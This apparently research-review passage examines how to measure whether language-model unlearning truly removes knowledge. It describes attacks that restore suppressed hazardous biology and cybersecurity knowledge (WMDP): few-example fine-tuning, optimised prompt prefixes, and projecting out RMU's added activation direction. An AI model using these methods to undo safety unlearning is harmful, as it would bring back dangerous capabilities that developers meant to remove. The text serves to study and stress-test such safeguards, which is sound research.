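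Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*. They made a seven-billion-weight Llama model forget ten TOFU authors, then tested whether it could name an author from details such as a birthplace and date of birth. One attack trained the model on other questions about the same ten authors. The other trained it on questions that asked for the names of different authors and had a similar sentence structure to the test questions. The second attack was consistently more effective. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, the first attack recovered nothing, while the second brought names back within a few updates.

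This is also good evidence against new learning. The model got credit only for an author's exact full name, which a never-taught model could hardly guess. The attack that worked was about other people, so the model recovered the names without seeing them in the attack. The other attack failed even though it included the missing names. For example, one of its questions was about where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born, and his name was the answer to a test question.

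Yoon, Hong and colleagues propose as an explanation that unlearning had mostly suppressed the phrasing of the answers. Each answer on the test is a stock phrase, such as "The full name of the author is", followed by the name. They found that unlearning raised the model's prediction error more on the phrase than on the name. Training on the same phrase with other names restored the phrase, and the forgotten names then returned. When they had GPT-4o rephrase the forget-set questions in many ways before unlearning, the names did not return after 50 unlearning steps. A different attack might still recover them.

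Even training on meaningless text can raise an unlearned model's score on the forgotten subject. The benchmark *BLUR* (2025) uses attack data of varying relevance to that subject, none of which contains the information needed to answer the test questions. Its results suggested that more relevant data recovers more. Yoon, Hong and colleagues noticed that the more relevant datasets were also larger, so the models had trained on them for more steps. When they used an equal number of steps for each dataset and took the best score along the way, most of the advantage disappeared. On questions about Harry Potter, the filler text "Lorem ipsum" recovered about as much as descriptions of the characters did, although it can't have taught the model anything about them. Their score measures overlap in wording with the base model's answers, though, so part of the increase could be a return of ordinary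 phrasing.

Measured recovery also depends on how the test is scored. On a four-choice question, an evaluator can take the letter to which the model assigns the highest probability, or leave the options out of the prompt and compare the probability of each option's text, averaged over its length. Feng and colleagues found that fine-tuning attacks brought unlearned models back to about the base model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions when they scored letters. They did not find the same recovery when they scored text, particularly after NPO.

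The differences were even larger in a test that searches for the shortest prompt that makes a model give the right answer. The test counts an answer as leaked if that prompt is short enough. When the model only had to choose a letter, RMU and NPO both reduced leakage slightly. When it had to write the answer, RMU reduced leakage but NPO increased it above the base model's level. NPO could therefore appear slightly effective or counterproductive, depending on the form of the answer.

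### Whether a prompt could contain the answers

Attacks that leave the weights unchanged can also add information, because a prompt contains information. Feng and colleagues examine an attack by Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) that searches for a string of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) to place before every question. The search used fewer than ten examples, but the string raised an unlearned Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to nearly 55%.

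Their objection is that the string is long enough to contain the answers. Specifying one of four options takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so 55% of about 1,300 answers takes

1,300 × 2 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits.

The model's vocabulary has nearly 32,000 tokens, so 100 tokens can hold about

100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits.

Feng and colleagues conclude that the string could have supplied new knowledge rather than reactivated old knowledge.

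The answers would need less room than this, because a model that guesses already gets 25% right. By a standard result on lossy compression, an ideal code needs about 0.29 bits per question to raise accuracy from 25% to 55%, or around 380 bits in total. The string has more than enough capacity for that, but this doesn't show that it contained the answers. The search could only use information it had access to, and the answers to ten questions amount to at most 20 bits. The model would also have to read the string as a lookup table for 1,300 questions, without having been trained to do so.

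The search also used the base model, which can answer many of the questions. It favoured strings that made the unlearned model's activations resemble the base model's, but it compared them only on its few examples. Those comparisons could provide a good deal of information about how the base model processes biology questions, but probably little about the answers to the other 1,290. The string therefore seems more likely to have reversed the suppression than to have stored the answers. Still, an attack that uses the base model is harder to interpret than one that uses only the unlearned model.

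To support their objection, Feng and colleagues trained a Llama model with one billion weights on the WMDP biology test until it had overfitted. They then used this model and seven questions to search for a string. When they placed the string before each question, the original model's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%, or roughly 180 more correct answers, so the overfitted model may well have passed on some of its knowledge through the string. But the string may also have helped a small model use knowledge it already had. Repeating the search with a model trained on shuffled answers would help separate these explanations.

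The benefit of such strings also depends on the answer format. In Feng and colleagues' test of the attack, accuracy was 53.9% when they scored letters but only 26.3% when they checked the answers the model wrote. This gap could mean that the string stores letters, or that it restores the model's ability to recognise the right option but not to produce it. The most informative check would be to run the same search on a model that was never taught the material. If that model's accuracy rose as much, the result would not be evidence of surviving knowledge.

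Feng and colleagues propose two principles for evaluation. Minimal information injection means that a test should not add information to the unlearned model. Downstream task awareness means that a test should reflect how people will use the model, including asking it open-ended questions. They recommend that evaluators set and disclose a budget for the information an attack may add, and report leakage in several formats. They also recommend treating any text the model still has memorised as proof that unlearning failed, and treating a failure to find such text as inconclusive.

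A strict budget may rule out the strong attacks needed to find well-hidden knowledge. When a never-taught model is available, it is better to use a strong attack and subtract what the attack teaches that model. The budget is most useful when there is no such model.

### Image classifiers with a true reference

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, avoided most of these difficulties by studying small image classifiers. Their forget set is a list of particular training images, so there is no dispute about what the model should forget. Training such a model takes about three hours on one graphics card, so they could train another without those images.

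Siddiqui and colleagues ran most of their experiments on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes. They unlearned 500 images, either all from the airplane class or from across the classes. A retrained model recognises typical airplanes almost perfectly because it has seen other airplanes, so there is no gap between it and the base model to measure. They therefore concentrated on atypical images, which a model usually gets right only if it has trained on them. The retrained model recognised just under 50% of these.

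Several unlearning methods also brought accuracy on the forgotten airplanes down to around 50%, so they appeared to match retraining. Siddiqui and colleagues then trained each model further on retained images only. Accuracy on the forgotten images rose to nearly 100% for three methods:

- SCRUB, which pushes the model's predictions on forgotten images away from the original ones.
- Circuit Breakers, which does the same to its activations.
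- Random relabelling, which trains it on wrong labels.

The retrained model stayed at about 50% after the same training, so new learning can't explain the rise. Net recovery is close to 100% if the base model remains near 100%.

The retrained reference model also improved when the attack gave it something useful to learn. When the attack included up to 100 of the forgotten airplanes, the model did slightly better on the remaining ones. It did not improve when the forgotten images came from all ten classes, presumably because one atypical image teaches a model little about another. In Siddiqui and colleagues' experiments, recovery was also somewhat weaker when the attack used unfamiliar images instead of the retained ones. Training on material that the model learned alongside the forgotten images seems to be especially effective at restoring its knowledge of them.

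In a smaller experiment on Imagenette, a set of higher-resolution photographs, the formulas rank the same methods differently. Siddiqui and colleagues introduced two of these methods, Weight Distortion and Weight Distance Regularisation. The last two columns are calculated by assuming that the base model scores 100% on these images, because it trained on them.

| Model | Before the attack | After training on retained images | Gap recovered | Net recovery |
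|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 67.5% | 63.5% | – | 0% |
| SCRUB | 85.7% | 93.4% | 54% | 82% |
| Weight Distortion | 74.0% | 78.9% | 19% | 42% |
| Weight Distance Regularisation | 84.4% | 73.9% | −68% | 28% |

The last model's accuracy fell during the attack, so its gap recovered is negative. But it recognised more of the forgotten images than the retrained model did, and net recovery reflects this. The exact values are very uncertain. All four scores before the attack correspond to whole numbers out of 77, so the test probably used only 77 images, and a difference of ten points could be due to chance.

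Unlearned models resisted the attack better when their weights had moved further from the base model's, and the two new methods build on this finding. Weight Distortion adds random noise to every weight and then trains the model on the retained images. On CIFAR-10, after a single pass of this training, the attack brought accuracy on the forgotten images to only 61%, a net recovery of roughly 20%. The protection reduced accuracy on new images to about 90%, compared with 93% or 94% for a method that resisted the attack less well.

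Siddiqui and colleagues also tried a standard privacy test, which predicts whether an image was in the training data. It was right 51.6% of the time for SCRUB and 52.2% for the retrained model, so it did not show that the SCRUB model would regain its knowledge of the forgotten images.

These experiments show clearly that suppressed information can return without anyone supplying it again. They are less informative about how often this happens in language models, which are far larger and can infer some forgotten facts from other facts.

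### A never-taught reference for language models

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, built a similar reference for small language models. They continued a model's training on ordinary text mixed with eight invented facts, four to forget and four to keep. The reference model had exactly the same training, but without the four facts to forget. They made 45 such pairs, using nine models from five families with five random seeds each, and from these produced 820 unlearned versions.

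Researchers often judge an unlearned model by how closely its predictions match a retrained model's on the wordings used in training. Yang and Yeung took the unlearned models that looked adequate by this criterion and tested them on paraphrases used in neither training nor unlearning. They measured the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, in nats, so a lower value means a higher probability. On average, the forgotten facts scored 2.82 nats below the level for facts that the model had never learned, with a confidence interval from 2.48 to 3.16. The models therefore gave the forgotten facts about 17 times (e^2.82) the probability expected if they had never learned them.

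Yang and Yeung infer that these versions still contained the knowledge and had only learned to suppress it in familiar wordings. To check how much retraining varies by chance, they rebuilt the reference three times for one model per family. Nine in ten facts differed by less than 0.93 nats in the median family and by less than 2.92 in the noisiest. An average of 2.82 over 948 measurements is therefore hard to attribute to chance. The models had at most 1.7 billion weights and each was trained to forget only four facts, so the size of the effect may be different in large models.

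The finding also matters for net recovery, because a net recovery of zero means little if the unlearned and never-taught models agree only on the wordings the developer used for unlearning. Evaluators should test both models on new wordings.

### When retraining is too expensive

Retraining a large language model for every unlearning test is infeasible. The most common workaround is to fine-tune a model on invented facts, as in TOFU and Random Birthdays, but facts taught this way seem unusually easy to forget.

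Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, compared the two kinds of knowledge in models that handle images and text. They unlearned real faces and landmarks that the models knew from their original training, as well as made-up people and landmarks that they had added by fine-tuning. Under NPO with identical settings, performance on the made-up subjects dropped sharply within the first pass through the data, while performance on the real ones declined much more slowly. One reason may be that a developer can always undo fine-tuning by returning to the earlier weights, without losing any of the model's other knowledge. Chew and colleagues didn't attack these models, so their result shows how quickly knowledge disappears, not whether it returns. But it supports Deeb and Roger's warning that testing on facts added by fine-tuning can make an unlearning method look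 better than it is.

Another substitute, from Yang and Yeung, compares the unlearned model's predictions on the forgotten facts with its predictions on similar invented facts that no model has seen. For each fact, they subtract the score of the model from before the facts were taught, to correct for some facts being harder to predict than others. If the unlearned model still predicts the forgotten facts better than the unseen ones, it has retained something. The test rejected the model that still knew the facts in all 45 cases and accepted the retrained reference in 44.

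Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. Of the unlearned versions that passed, only 28% differed from the never-learned level by no more than retrained models usually differ from one another. The test also accepted 28 of 45 models in which Yang and Yeung had left the knowledge intact and only lowered the output scores of the answers meant to be forgotten. It also requires a model from before the facts were learned, which usually doesn't exist for knowledge from the original training.

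The comparison fails altogether when a model can infer the forgotten facts from what it retains. On TOFU, a model retrained without the forgotten authors scored between about 0.5 and 2 nats on questions about them, while new questions outside the dataset scored around 8. Training on the other authors had evidently given it much of what it needed to answer the questions, which fits the improvement Feng and colleagues saw in Phi-1.5. As a result, the test rejected every unlearned model, and would have rejected them however good the unlearning was.

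If an evaluator is testing for knowledge from the original training and has no comparable model trained on filtered data, they can at least choose attack data that don't contain the answers, as *BLUR* does. The attack then can't teach the answers directly, but accidental patterns or practice with the format could still raise the score, and the evaluator has no estimate of that effect to subtract.

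The chance-corrected ratio still gives an upper limit on net recovery, because the formula's result falls as n rises and a never-taught model should do at least as well as guessing. In the opening example, that limit is 67.5%. Net recovery falls to 48% if the never-taught model reaches 40% after the attack, and to 13% if it reaches 50%.

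## Recovery curves: how much data and computation restoration takes

Net recovery, like the other fractions, describes a model after one attack of a particular length. A longer attack might restore much more. To find out, an evaluator can test the model repeatedly during the attack and plot a recovery curve, which shows accuracy on the forget set against the amount of data or computation used.

### What to read from the curve

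The recovery curve starts at the unlearned model's accuracy before the attack and flattens at a ceiling. An evaluator can read off how much data or computation the attack needs to reach any accuracy between the two. Dividing the area under the curve by the length of the attack gives the average accuracy over the attack.

Two invented models show why these numbers can disagree. Suppose a base model scores 64%, and the accuracy of an unlearned model after training on n examples is

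A(n) = C − (C − s) × exp(−n/k),

where s is the starting accuracy, C is the ceiling and k sets the pace. After k examples, the model has covered about 63% of the distance from s to C. Model X starts at 28%, has a ceiling of 45% and a k of 20. Model Y also starts at 28%, but has a ceiling of 64% and a k of 2,000.

| Examples in the attack | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.0% | 28.0% |
| 10 | 34.7% | 28.2% |
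| 100 | 44.9% | 29.8% |
| 1,000 | 45.0% | 42.2% |
| 10,000 | 45.0% | 63.8% |

Whether X or Y resists the attack better depends on the number of examples used. An evaluator who stops at 100 examples will conclude that Y resisted and X did not, but at 10,000 examples Y is back at the base model's level and X is still 19 points below it. The curves cross at about 1,280 examples, so an attacker with only a few documents would recover more knowledge from X than from Y, and one with a large collection would recover more from Y.

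The number of examples needed to reach a target accuracy depends just as much on the target. X needs about 25 examples to reach 40%, while Y needs about 810. Y needs about 1,890 to reach 50%, which X never reaches.

The area under the curve depends on the range and scale of the horizontal axis. On a linear axis covering an attack of 10,000 examples, X averages 45.0% and Y averages 56.8%. Attack sizes often span several orders of magnitude, so a logarithmic axis is a natural choice. It makes the step from 10 to 100 examples as wide as the step from 1,000 to 10,000. On a logarithmic axis from 1 to 10,000 examples, X averages 40.4% and Y averages 36.5%, which reverses their order. The area is therefore useful for comparing models only if everyone uses the same range and scale.

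A short attack also provides very little information about the ceiling. A third model with a ceiling of 35% and a k of 346 would score 29.8% after 100 examples, the same as Y, and the two curves would differ by less than 0.1 points up to then. By 10,000 examples they would be almost 29 points apart. With a test of realistic size, it would be impossible to distinguish the two models by fitting curves to the scores from the first 100 examples.

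Sampling error affects the estimated amount of data or computation differently from fractions, because its effect depends on the slope of the recovery curve. An error of a few points in accuracy changes the estimate only slightly where the curve is steep, but a great deal where it is flat. If each of Y's scores has an error of 5.5 points, the estimated number of examples needed to reach 50% could be anywhere from about 1,230 to 2,890.

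A thousand training steps on the same ten documents take about as much computation as a thousand steps on new documents, but require far less data. Whether data or computation is scarcer depends on the attacker, so a useful report gives the number of distinct examples, the number of steps and the number of examples in each step.

### Savings: the cost relative to first-time learning

A cost of 1,890 examples means little until we know how many examples the model would have needed if it had never learned the subject. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus faced a similar problem in the 1880s when he studied his own memory. He memorised lists of nonsense syllables, waited, and then learned the same lists again. Even when he could no longer recite a list, he often relearned it faster than he had first learned it. He called the difference savings:

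savings = (cost of first learning − cost of relearning) / cost of first learning.

If a list took 20 minutes to learn at first and 12 minutes to relearn, the savings are 40%. This measure can detect a memory too weak to recall. Researchers studying unlearning in image classifiers later used a related measure, relearning time, the amount of training an unlearned model needs to regain its accuracy on the forgotten data.

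Ebbinghaus could time his own first learning. For a language model, nobody knows how much of the original training went into learning a single subject, because the relevant text was mixed in with everything else. The practical substitute is to run the same attack on a never-taught model. If N_u is the cost for the unlearned model to reach a chosen accuracy and N_t is the cost for the never-taught model, then

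savings = 1 − N_u / N_t.

Suppose a never-taught model also starts at 28% and has a ceiling of 64%, with a k of 5,000. It needs about 4,720 examples to reach 50%, while model Y needs 1,890, so Y's savings are 60%. To reach 40%, the never-taught model needs about 2,030 examples and X needs 25, so X's savings at that level are almost 99%. X's savings at 50% are undefined because it never reaches that accuracy. Savings compare how much training two models need to reach the same accuracy, whereas net recovery compares their accuracy after the same attack.

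### Recovery from a handful of examples

Early measurements found that restoring hazardous knowledge took very little data and computation. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three altered versions of Zephyr-7B on between 5 and 1,000 examples. One was the RMU model that Li and colleagues had released. Łucki's team made the other two, one with NPO and one with direct preference optimisation (DPO), an ordinary safety-training method that they used to teach the model to refuse questions about the hazardous knowledge. The examples came from the forget set, from a retain set of general biology, or from Wikipedia articles with little connection to either.

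The base model scored 64.4% on WMDP's biology questions. The results for the smallest attacks follow, with the best result reported for five examples.

| Version | Before the attack | After 5 forget-set examples | After 10 retain-set examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 62.4% | 61.6% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 47.4% | 52.7% |
| DPO | 27.9% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

Łucki and colleagues trained on five examples and restored 94% of the accuracy that RMU had removed. Training on ten examples from the retain set restored 92%. In both cases they trained on each example three times, one at a time, so the run with five examples took only 15 steps.

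They describe this pace as disproportionately fast, although they had no model that had never been taught the material to compare it with. The result is convincing even without that comparison. After training on the ten retain-set examples, the RMU model answered about 400 more of the 1,273 questions correctly, and ten texts on other areas of biology can hardly contain 400 answers. Practice with the question format can't explain the gain either, because the model trained on plain text.

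Recovering the lost accuracy took more data with NPO than with the other two versions, but the fine-tuning experiments gave no sign that NPO had reduced how much could be recovered. Five examples restored about half of the accuracy it had lost, and 1,000 examples from the retain set restored all of it, as they did for the other two versions. This supports a more modest conclusion than that of Łucki and colleagues, who took NPO's general resistance to their attacks as a sign of deeper unlearning.

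Even the difference between RMU and NPO in how much data and computation restoration takes is uncertain, because the attacks on NPO and DPO used multiple-choice questions instead of plain text. Feng and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, suggest that an attack's format can change how many examples it needs.

The multiple-choice format can also inflate measured recovery. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest option gives 46% accuracy on WMDP's biology questions. A model could therefore rise from 30% to 46% by learning to choose the longest option, without regaining any knowledge of biology. The NPO model reached 47.4%, barely above that level, after training on multiple-choice questions written by a language model, and the correct answers to those questions may well tend to be the longest too. The RMU model's 62.4% is much too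 high to be explained this way.

Hu and colleagues had also reversed unlearning in 2024 by fine-tuning on small amounts of loosely related text. Their attack is among the smallest in O'Brien and colleagues' list of earlier attacks. It used at most 15 distinct examples and 8 steps of 4 examples each, or 32 examples processed in all, compared with 3,000 in Łucki and colleagues' largest attack. An attack this small is enough to show that a method has failed, but a method that survives it has been tested only at the beginning of its recovery curve, where model Y also looked safe.

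### A curve for models that never read the text

To measure how long first-time learning takes, O'Brien and colleagues trained language models from scratch on filtered data. Their models have 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. The stronger of two filters discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list of about 6,000 specialist terms, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training. In a final, shorter phase, the weaker filter used a second model to keep harmless documents that would otherwise have been discarded. The researchers compared the filtered models with one trained on unfiltered data.

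O'Brien and colleagues removed 405 WMDP questions that three other language models had all answered correctly from the options alone. They also ran a version of the test that scores the text of each option separately, as Feng and colleagues did. Both changes make it harder for a model to score well without knowing the answers.

| Model before the attack | Questions without shortcuts | Options scored separately |
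|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% |
| Stronger filter | 35.4% | 24.4% |
| Weaker filter | 34.0% | 26.8% |

On the first test, the filtered models still score about 10 points above chance. Some relevant text may have got past the filters, or the models may be using general biology to rule out options. Lack of practice with the multiple-choice format doesn't explain the gap between them and the unfiltered model. When O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents about other subjects, both gained about 2 points, which left the gap unchanged.

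The attack then trained each model for two passes over WMDP's forget set of 24,453 scientific papers, which took about 10,000 steps, 305 million tokens and around 17 hours on two GPUs. O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models resisted the attack throughout, so teaching them what the unfiltered model knew would take at least 10,000 steps.

They also attacked versions of the unfiltered model that they had protected after training. One of the methods was Circuit Breaking, which, like RMU, alters the activations that hazardous text produces. They report that filtering withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as existing post-training protections. If we read that as a ratio of the fine-tuning needed to restore the knowledge, the protected models had savings of more than 90%.

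A comparison with Łucki and colleagues' experiment gives a much larger ratio. Their texts were at most 1,024 tokens long, so the five-example attack on RMU processed at most about 15,000 tokens over three passes. O'Brien and colleagues' attack used roughly 20,000 times as much text. The exact ratio means little because the models and test questions differ, but a gap this large is hard to explain unless the RMU model still had most of the knowledge.

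The clearest contrast came from training on text unrelated to the subject. When O'Brien and colleagues repeated the procedure with Wikipedia articles, the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not improve, while Circuit Breaking quickly stopped working. The articles taught the filtered models nothing useful for the test, so the Circuit Breaking models' gains must have come mainly from knowledge already in their weights. Siddiqui and colleagues saw the same pattern in image classifiers.

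On the questions without shortcuts, the filtered and unfiltered models' scores differ by only 8 or 9 points, and a score based on 868 questions has a margin of error of about 3.3 points. An evaluator using these models could therefore tell whether an attack had restored nearly everything or nearly nothing, but would struggle to distinguish a net recovery of 40% from one of 60%.

The attack also took little computation in absolute terms, using about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could probably run thousands, and they expect good data to be harder to obtain than computation. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to create, even though they are a fairly harmless substitute for truly dangerous material. They therefore consider the number of relevant documents a better measure of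 an attacker's difficulty than hours of computation.

### When filtering misses some of the text

A model trained on filtered data is a good substitute for one that was never taught the subject only if the filter removes the relevant text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) examines this problem in models trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the knowledge to remove. A weak filter drops only the articles labelled as biology. A strict filter also drops those on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment, which removes more of the biology scattered across other subjects but also removes useful knowledge.

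The paper's method, Selective Gradient Masking, keeps the biology articles but restricts which weights they can change during training, so that the biology knowledge collects in designated weights that the developer can then remove. The method gave a better trade-off between removing biology knowledge and keeping other knowledge than either filter did. It also removed more biology knowledge than filtering when some labels were wrong, possibly because unlabeled biology articles still mostly changed the designated weights, judging by the size of the training updates.

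These comparisons use the model's prediction error on biology text, so they show where a recovery curve starts but not how much data and computation recovery takes. They still matter for choosing a reference model. If the filter misses some of the text it should remove, the reference model has already learned part of the subject. It then reaches any chosen accuracy sooner than a truly never-taught model would, and savings calculated from it will be too low. An overly broad filter has the opposite effect. O'Brien and colleagues' stronger filter removed a lot of ordinary biology along with hazardous biology, and a model that lacks the background will probably take longer to learn the advanced material.

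### Models with the same answers and different curves

In a smaller experiment from *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion tokens of Korean. They trained a second model of the same design on the English text only. This second model is a cleaner reference because it was never taught Korean.

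They then gave ordinary unlearning the best possible target, the English-only model's next-word probabilities. They trained the bilingual model to match these probabilities on both English and Korean text until almost no difference remained. Training one model to copy another's probabilities is called distillation. They also distilled the English-only model into a new model with random initial weights in the same way.

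All three models now behaved almost identically. Lee and colleagues trained each on Korean for 500 steps at several learning rates, and for each number of steps they used the rate that recovered the most. The formerly bilingual model learned Korean much faster than the never-taught model. The copy that started from random weights learned at about the same pace as the never-taught model. The results were similar when the forgotten skill was multiplication and division and the retained skill was addition and subtraction.

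This is strong evidence that matching a never-taught model's answers is not enough for removal. The formerly bilingual model behaved nearly the same as the others before the attack, so its faster relearning must come from something left in its weights. That could be the Korean vocabulary itself or other internal structure that is useful for Korean, since either would speed up relearning.

Developers don't normally have a never-taught model to copy, so Lee and colleagues unlearned the bilingual model with each of three existing methods and distilled each result into a model with random weights. The new model started with none of the old weights, so any knowledge of Korean had to reach it through the unlearned model's outputs. For all three methods, the distilled model relearned more slowly than the unlearned one, and in some cases its curve came close to that of the never-taught model.

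How well distillation works seems to depend on the unlearning method used before it. On arithmetic, RMU left the model with 62% accuracy on the retained skill and 6.8% on the forgotten one. A method that trains the model to spread its probability evenly over possible answers did better, with 80% on the retained skill and 1.3% on the forgotten one. Distillation was less effective after RMU on arithmetic, but it still improved on RMU alone.

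### Recovery cost as an adjustable quantity

Distilling into random weights means training a new model, which is expensive. Lee and colleagues therefore developed a cheaper version, called UNDO, that damages the unlearned model's weights only partly before repairing them by distillation. The damaged weights are

θ_damaged = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + αβN,

where N is random noise and β sets its scale. At α = 0 the weights are unchanged. At α = 1 nothing of the old weights remains, and if β is also 1, the model is back to a standard random start. Lee and colleagues tried values of α from 0.1 to 0.8 and distilled each model until it had regained at least 95% of its teacher's performance on the retained skill, or had gone through the training data once.

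To score the result, they locate each model between two references, the unlearned model without this treatment and the never-taught model:

robustness = (P_UNDO − P_unlearned) / (P_never-taught − P_unlearned),

where P is performance on the forgotten skill after relearning. If the unlearned model relearns to 80%, the never-taught model to 20% and the UNDO model to 35%, the robustness is 45/60, or 75%. This is one minus a version of net recovery in which the untreated unlearned model takes the place of the base model.

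Robustness and the computation needed for the repair both increased with α. For Korean, the relationship was roughly linear, and even α = 0.2 made relearning noticeably slower. For arithmetic, meaningful improvements began at about α = 0.55. At the strongest settings, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data while using 60% to 80% of the computation and labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

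In these experiments, resistance to recovery is a matter of degree. As α rises, the relearning curves shift gradually from a suppressed model's curve towards a never-taught model's. Because the attack lasted only 500 steps, the experiments don't show whether the intermediate models would level off lower or catch up with more training, as model Y did.

The results were weaker on a model closer to practical use. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO with α = 0.25 to Gemma-2-2B, an open model with about two billion weights, after unlearning WMDP's biology or cybersecurity material. They tested the model with seven attacks, and it relearned the material more slowly than without UNDO in every configuration. But its score on general knowledge was 4.88% lower on average, and other unlearning methods achieved a similar balance between robustness and general ability. Lee and colleagues suspect that they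 repaired the model too little, since the distillation used only 0.015% as much text as the original training. The comparison also didn't include a Gemma model that was never taught the material, so it ranks the methods but doesn't measure how close any of them came to removing it.

### The objection to relearning time

Deeb and Roger object that relearning time, as a measure of unlearning, has no baseline and favours methods that merely slow training. The fifteen steps in Łucki and colleagues' results are obviously fast, but if a model had needed 1,500, we couldn't tell from the number alone whether it was recovering knowledge it still had or learning it again. Favouring methods that slow training is a problem in practice because some protections, such as RepNoise, aim to make fine-tuning difficult.

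The learning curve of a model never taught the material answers the first part of the objection by supplying the missing baseline. The attacker's advantage can then be expressed as a ratio instead of a number of steps. When an unlearned model learns much faster than a never-taught one, as in Lee and colleagues' experiment, that is good evidence that something useful survived unlearning.

The second part is harder to answer because slow training can hide savings. A model might keep enough knowledge to reach 50% after 1,890 examples, when a never-taught model needs 4,720. If unlearning also makes the first model learn everything two and a half times more slowly, it will need about 4,720 examples too. The two curves will then coincide and the savings will be zero, even though the model still has the knowledge.

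O'Brien and colleagues found some evidence that slower relearning does not always mean a model knows less. They added deliberately false biology documents to the training of filtered models, hoping to make them more resistant. The models then seemed slightly slower to learn the real material during fine-tuning, as measured by multiple-choice questions. On other tests, however, the false documents often raised the models' scores on hazardous biology.

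An evaluator can check for a general slowdown by training both models on a neutral subject that neither has learned. If the unlearned model in the example needs 2,500 examples to learn it and the never-taught model needs 1,000, the evaluator can divide the amount of training the unlearned model needed to relearn the forgotten subject by 2.5, which brings the savings back to 60%. This correction assumes that the slowdown is general. If an unlearning method slows training only on the forgotten subject, the check won't detect the slowdown and the savings will stay hidden. Trying many training settings, as Deeb and Roger did with RepNoise, helps with both kinds of slowdown, although no search can cover every setting.

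A recovery curve that falls below the never-taught model's is easier to interpret. Model X stays at 45% however long the attack continues, while the invented never-taught model passes that level after about 3,200 examples and reaches 59% after 10,000. If X had only lost the knowledge, it should have relearned it as well as the never-taught model learned it. Its low ceiling must therefore come at least partly from damage to its ability to learn the subject, or from an attack that suits it badly. However, its savings of almost 99% at the 40% level suggest that some of the knowledge was never removed.

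## Where recovery stops: methods that alter internal representations

When an attack recovers little of the targeted knowledge, unlearning may have removed that knowledge or damaged the model, or the attack may have been badly chosen. RMU is a good test case for telling these causes apart, because researchers know roughly how it changes a model's activations and can try to reverse that change directly. Different attacks on RMU have recovered very different levels of accuracy.

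### What RMU does to activations

RMU trains a model on the forget set and the retain set together. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, write the quantity it minimises as

L = α_f · E‖h(x_f) − c·u‖² + α_r · E‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖².

Here x_f is a text from the forget set and x_r is a text from the retain set. h(x) is the model's activations at a chosen layer, and h₀(x) is the original model's activations at the same layer. The vector u is a random unit vector, and c sets how far training pushes the activations in that direction. Double bars denote a vector's length, E is an average over texts, and α_f and α_r weight the two terms.

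The forget term is smallest when every hazardous text produces the same activations, c·u, which carry no information about the text, and the retain term is smallest when other texts produce the same activations as before unlearning. RMU usually changes weights in only three layers, the chosen one and the two before it. On hazardous text, the later layers then receive activations unlike those they received in training. In Zephyr-7B, the length of the activations jumps at this point, and the model may answer a hazardous question with little more than line breaks and the word "The".

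This design makes complete removal unlikely from the start. The later layers keep their original weights, so any knowledge stored there survives.

Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (*Beyond forgetting*, 2026) tested a close variant called Representational Addition (RAd), whose target is the original activation plus c·u instead of c·u alone. With a fixed random vector, Zephyr-7B's average accuracy on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions fell from 54.4% to 26.5%. With a new vector at every training step, it fell only to 53.1%, which they attribute to pushes in different directions cancelling out. The method therefore needs one constant direction, which an attacker can look for.

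Dang, Hoang and colleagues compare unlearning to planting a backdoor, a flaw that makes a model misbehave whenever a trigger word appears. They found that a single forget-set word in an otherwise ordinary question could disturb an unlearned model's answer. They also estimate how random noise in the activations affects prediction error:

E[ℓ(z + v)] ≈ ℓ(z) + (μ/2) · Tr(H),

where ℓ is the error, z the activations, v noise with variance μ in each dimension, and Tr(H) a measure of how sharply the error curves upwards around z. The error rises even though nobody has deleted a fact. The approximation assumes small noise, while RMU's vector is large, so it explains why the error rises better than it explains by how much.

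The trigger experiments support only part of the conclusion that unlearning hides knowledge instead of erasing it, because a word could trigger gibberish whether or not the knowledge behind it was intact. Recovery attacks are a more direct test.

### Cancelling the added direction

In 2024, two researchers spent a few days testing whether cancelling RMU's direction would bring the knowledge back. They ran the original Zephyr-7B and the RMU version released by Li and colleagues on a set of hazardous prompts and averaged the difference between the two models' activations. Scaled to length 1, this average gives an estimate û of the added direction. They then replaced each activation a with

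a′ = a − (a · û) û,

which removes the part of a that lies along û and leaves the rest alone. They estimated one direction for biology and another for cybersecurity, and cancelled both at once.

The model mostly wrote coherent text again. Its accuracy on WMDP also rose, recovering about 71% of the gap in biology and 45% in cybersecurity. Based on the scores Łucki and colleagues measured for the same two models, recovering 71% of the gap corresponds to a biology accuracy of about 54%, compared with 64% for the base model. Some of the new answers were fluent but wrong. On one virology question, for example, the base model named a mutation, but the repaired model replied that none was known.

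The researchers therefore divided RMU's effect into a shallow part and a deep part. The shallow part is the direction RMU adds, which dominates the activations until the attack cancels it. The deep part is whatever keeps accuracy below the base model's after the attack.

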